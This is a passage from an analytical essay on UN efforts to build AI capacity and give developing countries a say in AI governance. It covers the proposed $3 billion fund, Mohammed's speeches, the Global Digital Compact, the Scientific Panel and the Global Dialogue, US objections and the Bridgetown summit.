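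Her later speeches were about delivery. allAfrica's *Africa Urged to Move From Policy Design to Delivery of Scale* (2026) reported that in June she called on Africa to move from "promising pilots to measurable impact" and complained that successful projects stay fragmented and are not copied. ThisDay's *UN Deputy Chief Urges African Leaders to Translate Commitments into Action* (2026) reported that in July she asked African leaders to turn commitments into measurable action and said that finance should create opportunities as well as raise money. She does not apply this to AI in either report, but the argument fits AI too. Guterres's 2025 report warned that many AI pilots with no way to scale them up could slow progress. A pilot often runs on a grant in a clinic chosen because it works well, while a national programme needs money from the health budget every year, including for clinics that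 work badly.

### What $3 billion would buy

The $3 billion figure comes from Guterres. Mohammed endorsed the idea of a fund in 2024 without naming an amount. Guterres called the sum less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true for companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple. His comparison shows that someone could afford the fund, but not that $3 billion would be enough.

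Two sources attribute much larger estimates to ITU. Tech Digest's report on a speech by Ralph Mupita, who runs the African telecoms company MTN, puts the cost of closing Africa's infrastructure gap by 2030 at $96 billion. According to UNCTAD's account of its 2025 conference, ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, put Africa's needs by the same year at $2.6 trillion, about 27 times as much.

The larger figure is almost certainly for the whole world. In 2025, the ITU estimated that getting everyone online by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and Africa's entire economy produces only about $3 trillion a year. The $96 billion figure is plausible for Africa alone, but it seems to belong with a 2020 ITU estimate that put the worldwide cost at $428 billion. If so, it is probably too low now. Both figures are mainly for internet access, so neither covers the cost of giving Africa its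 own AI industry.

| Estimate | Amount | $3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| SDG shortfall in developing countries | over $4 trillion a year | under 0.08% |
| Infrastructure, Africa, by 2030 | $96 billion | 3.1% |
| Infrastructure, probably worldwide, by 2030 | $2.6 trillion | 0.12% |

The fund would cover about six and a half hours of the SDG shortfall. Nobody has proposed it to close that shortfall, though, so it is fairer to judge it by what it could do in the countries it is for. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Split evenly among them, $3 billion comes to about $33 million each, or $8 million a year for four years. If a country spent a third of its share on top AI processors at 2025 prices of $30,000 to $40,000, it could buy around 300, before paying for a building, power or staff.

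For a small country that starts with nothing, this might be enough to train some specialists, collect some data and run a modest cluster. Guterres's report assumes that the minimum capacity will at first be similar in scale across countries. That is hard to believe of both Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and Ethiopia, with well over 100 million. The fund could concentrate on fewer countries, and the report does use the word "cohort", but then most of the 92 would have to wait.

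Raising even this much may be hard. One of the report's suggestions is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Reaching the AI fund's $3 billion target would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report cites as inspiration a charge on airline tickets, which has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, still less than the fund's target. Passengers in countries such as France had to pay that charge, whereas the technology companies would donate voluntarily.

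The report also proposes AI bonds, modelled on bonds that raise money early for vaccines. Donors make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors provide the cash now, and the donors' payments repay the investors. The money arrives sooner, but donors still have to provide it. This arrangement also suits vaccines better than chips, which may be obsolete long before the last payment.

### What has arrived without the fund

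Some governments have gone ahead on their own. In June 2025 the UN Development Programme and Italy launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome. Neto announced a programme to help African ventures get compute, another for entrepreneurs building infrastructure, and a coalition on access to computing that published a market assessment the same day. The programmes he described were open for applications, but he gave no number of processors or amount of money, so the launch is not yet evidence that the hub has given African developers more compute.

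The British-backed project in Cape Town is more concrete. In February 2026 David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, announced an investment in what he called Africa's first dedicated public-sector AI computing cluster, at the University of Cape Town. Canada's International Development Research Centre is a partner in the wider British programme, which coordinates its spending with the Gates Foundation, Germany, Japan and Sweden. According to Digital Watch, the cluster will have modern GPUs, faster storage and better networking, and should help researchers who pay far more for computing than colleagues in Germany or Britain. Lammy described the benefits he hoped for, so the cluster has yet to show results.

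Both projects build on existing strength. Cape Town has one of the continent's leading universities, and the Rome hub looks for entrepreneurs who are ready or nearly ready to grow. That is a sensible way to get results, but it leaves out many of the people the UN fund is meant for. In 2025, African leaders resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times the size of the UN's. Guterres warned in his report that several announcements of this kind had no clear source of money. He also found that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent initiatives.

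In September, South Korea's president suggested a Global AI Hub (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). In November, participants at a UN summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), which is close to what Mohammed asked for in 2024. These new schemes may compete with one another for the same few donors, a risk Guterres's report had already warned about.

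The Advisory Body also had doubts about the Joint SDG Fund, whose digital window Mohammed announced in 2023. It found that the fund struggled to raise private money, had little AI expertise and did not always give money to recipients other than UN bodies. This is a reasonable argument for a new fund, though it would have to raise money from the same donors.

### Aid, electricity and schools

Aid is shrinking. Claver Gatete, who heads the UN Economic Commission for Africa, said at the June forum that governments could no longer count on the support they used to get. Guterres argues in his 2025 report that cutting AI investment now would be "short-sighted" because the technology will shape economies for decades, and that the countries it helps will become new markets. He may be right about the benefits, but a company that pays to train programmers in Niger has no guarantee that they will become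 its customers, so it has a reason to let other companies pay instead.

With a shrinking budget, money for AI could also displace other spending. Three billion dollars over three years is about half a per cent a year of the $212 billion in official aid that rich countries gave in 2024, so it could not displace much aid overall. The trade-off could be much sharper within one poor country's budget, and it also depends on who pays. Microsoft would probably not have funded a school instead of donating computing time, whereas an aid ministry might have funded one instead of giving a grant for AI. The report's idea of cancelling debts in exchange for spending on AI is riskier still, because a finance minister free to choose might spend the savings on nurses.

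Supporters can reply that AI needs electricity and schools too. The World Bank lists dependable electricity and internet, local data, skills and strong institutions as foundations for adopting AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026). Mohammed's speech on partnerships supports this reply, though she was not making that argument. She said Africa had 85 per cent of the world's electricity deficit and called water, energy, industry and cities "infrastructure for everything else".

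The reply is correct, but it supports spending on electricity more than a separate AI fund, because GPUs need power and a power line is useful even to a village with no AI. The $3 billion, meant mostly for skills, data and compute, will not build many power stations. The reply is most convincing for the cheaper remedies, such as language data and training for officials, and least convincing for national computing clusters in places where hospitals still lose power. The cheaper remedies take little from the electricity budget and can use computers elsewhere. In Lesotho, the first country to use the UN's new strategy programme, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has started with the question of how to get access to compute when energy and water are scarce.

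## Who sets the rules for AI

Mohammed wants poorer countries to have a say in the rules for AI as well as the means to use it. Rules made elsewhere affect these countries even when they have no say. By the time a clinic in Malawi buys a diagnostic tool, people in other countries have usually decided which tests it must pass, in which languages, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A country could have plenty of computing power and skilled staff and still have no influence over these decisions.

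At the Africa Day meeting in July 2025, Mohammed said that African countries were too often "absent from the tables where global decisions are made" yet "first to feel the impact". She was talking about global decisions in general, and mentioned AI only to praise Morocco's research. Her point about absence applies well to AI, but her point about impact fits climate change or a rise in interest rates better, because rich countries may well feel AI's effects on jobs first.

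One reason to include every country in setting AI rules is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is that rules work better if they apply everywhere. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave both reasons in 2024, warning that countries might otherwise compete by lowering their standards and that nobody would have a full view of incidents that cross borders. Fairness supports including every country whatever the rule, but the second argument is stronger for some rules than for others, a distinction Mohammed does not make. The United States and China have nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so an agreement between them on training powerful models would matter more than one among all other countries. The other 191 UN members matter a great deal for rules on how companies sell AI and how hospitals or police forces use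 it.

### The 118 countries

The Advisory Body also produced the most widely repeated figure on representation. It checked which governments had endorsed or joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles, a statement by G7 ministers, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and a declaration from the Global Partnership on AI.

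| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The seven countries that were party to all the initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all of them, and that half of the finding is mostly a result of the sample. The figure of 118 countries party to none is more reliable, but the Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The count is good evidence that rich countries had been making agreements about AI in small groups that didn't include most African governments, but not that those governments had never discussed AI internationally.

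IPS's *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South*, a 2025 news report, repeats the finding carefully, describing the 118 countries as missing from "a sample of non-UN AI governance initiatives". The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* leaves out the sample and describes them as absent from "AI governance discussions". Guterres went further in November 2026, when, according to allAfrica, he said that 111 of the countries at that July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's 194 members had adopted a worldwide recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. UNESCO's head, Khaled El-Anani, pointed this out at the Dialogue itself, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). Guterres's number probably comes from the Advisory Body's count, without the qualification that it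 covered only a sample of initiatives.

Mohammed avoided this mistake at the China–Zambia meeting, where she cited the Advisory Body's report but not the figure.

### What she asked for and what governments agreed

Mohammed spoke at ECOSOC in 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact. She welcomed the first draft and asked for "more ambition, not less", according to the text that the UN Sustainable Development Group published. She wanted governments to look beyond "narrow national interests" and to hold both the makers and users of AI accountable. She also called for common standards and harmonised regulation, with human rights "at the core".

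The text became less ambitious in at least one respect. In the first draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the governments' objective was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". By September it was to "enhance international governance" of AI, which a government can do just by taking part in useful discussions. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, reports complaints that the wording grew vaguer with each revision so that everyone could accept it, and that it gave too little weight to human rights law.

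The complaint about human rights seems a little harsh. In the final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments commit to upholding human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. The AI section repeats this commitment, but the compact includes no way to enforce it.

Mohammed got much less than she wanted on regulation. Governments agreed to support the "interoperability and compatibility" of their approaches by sharing good practice. Interoperable rules can differ as long as they work together, for example if Kenya accepts a safety test carried out in Brazil, whereas harmonised rules are the same or nearly so. Governments also said they would carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", and they limited all of it to non-military uses. They left common standards to the technical bodies that write them and asked those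 bodies to cooperate.

The AI section recognises the need for the "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". Its most concrete commitments are to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both inside the UN.

At the China–Zambia meeting, Mohammed said the Compact included "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of Artificial Intelligence". This claim is hard to defend as worded. UNESCO's recommendation came three years earlier, though she could fairly object that the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. The two General Assembly resolutions are stronger counterexamples, because all UN members belong to the Assembly and it adopted both earlier in 2024. China, one of her hosts that day, led the second. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, that resolution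 already supported developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in AI governance.

It would be more accurate to make the narrower claim that the Compact was the first agreement among all UN members to set up standing bodies on AI. But it is not binding, and the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's, which European states and a few others drafted.

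She also called the Compact "the first collective effort to reach agreed interoperability standards". The Advisory Body had counted 117 AI standards from international technical bodies by mid-2024, so other efforts to set standards were already under way. But it also found that these bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety", which supports her view that more common ground was needed.

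### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Neither of the new institutions can make rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out what each may do.

**The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they chose not to recommend policies in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

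No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four seats. This gives developing countries far more weight on the panel than they have in the industry. But the panel can only summarise existing studies, and economic studies of AI focus heavily on rich countries. A Ghanaian member could point out that nobody has studied informal traders in Accra, but the panel has no mandate to commission that study.

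**The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, write a summary, which governments do not negotiate or vote on. After the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will inform a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

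Guterres opened the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that every country had a seat and that "193 nations" were taking part together. Every country did have a seat, but about 30 sent no delegation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. That is still more than twice as many countries as took part in at least one of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives.

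The number of countries attending limits what each can contribute. If every delegation spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take over eight hours. Travel is also an obstacle for developing countries, because the General Assembly left support for their participants to voluntary donations.

Some evidence suggests that including more governments changes which topics get discussed. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is broadly consistent with Mohammed's argument, which implies that a meeting of AI companies and safety researchers would probably have spent less time on electricity and skills.

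The co-chairs' summary largely agrees with Mohammed about AI divides. In an extract on the *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page of ODET, the UN's digital office, they write that gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions "continue to shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI". They want countries to build capacity, "not access alone", and call sustained investment essential, but they give no amount or deadline and do not say who should pay. They also write that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which is close to what Mohammed told the General Assembly in 2021. Although these diplomats are sympathetic to her view, they describe the UN as a "convening platform" and do not call it a regulator.

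### The American objection

The General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, and the United States let the resolution pass. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

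The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to a Russian nominee. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Another 72 member states cast no vote, so the result is better evidence of American isolation than of universal enthusiasm. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

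The panel may not prescribe anything and so cannot regulate, which makes the American complaint about regulation wrong if taken literally. The complaint is more reasonable as a worry about where the process might lead. At the Dialogue five months later, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, and said that systems with global reach "must meet standards". A government that opposes such international rules has reason to object early.

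American power is the practical problem for Mohammed's case. UN rules that the United States rejects would do little to constrain the companies with most of the world's compute, unless other countries made compliance a condition of doing business. The United States is still participating. It sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, where she stressed growth and adoption.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are building their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on a "pro-growth" approach to AI in June, and that 29 signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. These groups give some developing countries another place to be heard, but Washington or Beijing has largely set the terms.

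### Attendance, money and corporate power

Many of the UN's critics in the Global South want it to do more. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, said that the UN should remain the main forum for AI governance. But it also asked for a move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". It wanted governments to set up the proposed AI fund, make technology transfer compulsory and give developing countries a real part in designing safety tests. Mohammed has made a similar complaint about development in general. According to allAfrica, she said in June 2026 that the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex, required more than commitments.

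The South Centre's test is a good one because people could apply it. By July 2027, they could check whether the fund has money or how many countries can test an AI system in their own languages. It is much harder to check whether countries have "strengthened cooperation".

Two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made a more radical criticism in a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights group, published before the Dialogue. They argue that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that the many AI summits have failed to tackle this. They want a binding treaty on transnational corporations, a moratorium on the sale of systems such as spyware and remote biometric recognition, and publicly owned computing. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern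 Foundation, similarly told IPS that countries in the Global South should share ownership, since being consulted is not enough.

Attendance does not change who owns the data centres. Governments wrote in the Compact that fair inclusion "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but its AI section contains no measure for doing so. After the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, held discussions in Geneva. Participants concluded that UN processes had created places to talk but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency".

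The campaigners' remedies are even harder to achieve than Mohammed's, because a binding treaty needs the consent of governments, and one of the most important governments objected even to a panel that writes reports.

Setting conditions on market access may be a more promising approach. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that her government should be able to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there. It would be much harder for the company to give up the whole Caribbean and the African Union if they all set the same condition. This is a stronger argument for common rules than any that Mohammed gave in her 2024 speeches, and the approach doesn't require every country to agree.

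### Bridgetown, and how much should be the same

Mottley was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. South Africa had asked the Assembly in September to commit to a global framework for governing AI, according to *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026).

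At the close of the summit, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, Xinhua reported. So far this is only a call for talks, and his successor will have to pursue it. A year is also short for almost 200 governments, which took 11 months after adopting the Compact to agree how the panel and the Dialogue would work.

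The Bridgetown plan also raises a difficulty in Mohammed's position. In the same ECOSOC speech she asked for harmonised regulation and for AI that would "respect diversity of cultures" and promote local data. Given the present balance of expertise, identical rules everywhere would probably reflect the culture of the countries that already write most of the standards. The South Centre's answer was "interoperability, not uniformity", and by September 2024 Mohammed was also speaking of interoperability.

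Common standards and local choice fit together fairly well in safety testing. Guterres told the summit that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, but he also wanted common terms, comparable evaluations and a stronger ability to test systems locally (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Countries could agree on how to run a test and report the results, while testers in Nigeria write the questions in Hausa and decide which local scams to include. A regulator in Ghana could then use the Nigerian results without adopting Nigeria's laws.

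Data are harder to set rules for. The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource" whose use they control, and the campaigners reject "one-size-fits-all" rules for data that cross borders. But Mohammed wants to pool data for everyone who needs them. A government can't keep full control of a collection of recordings and also let anyone in the world copy it. It could share some collections and license others, but someone would have to decide which. The campaigners would give communities a say in that decision, but a ministry that wants the licence fees may not agree.

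Human rights and respect for culture can also conflict. For example, a government might order a chatbot to refuse questions about contraception and call this a matter of local values. Mohammed put human rights "at the core", which suggests that they should take priority, and governments accept in the Compact that their digital laws must comply with human rights law. But governments also promise to respect national policies, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can rule on a conflict between these commitments.
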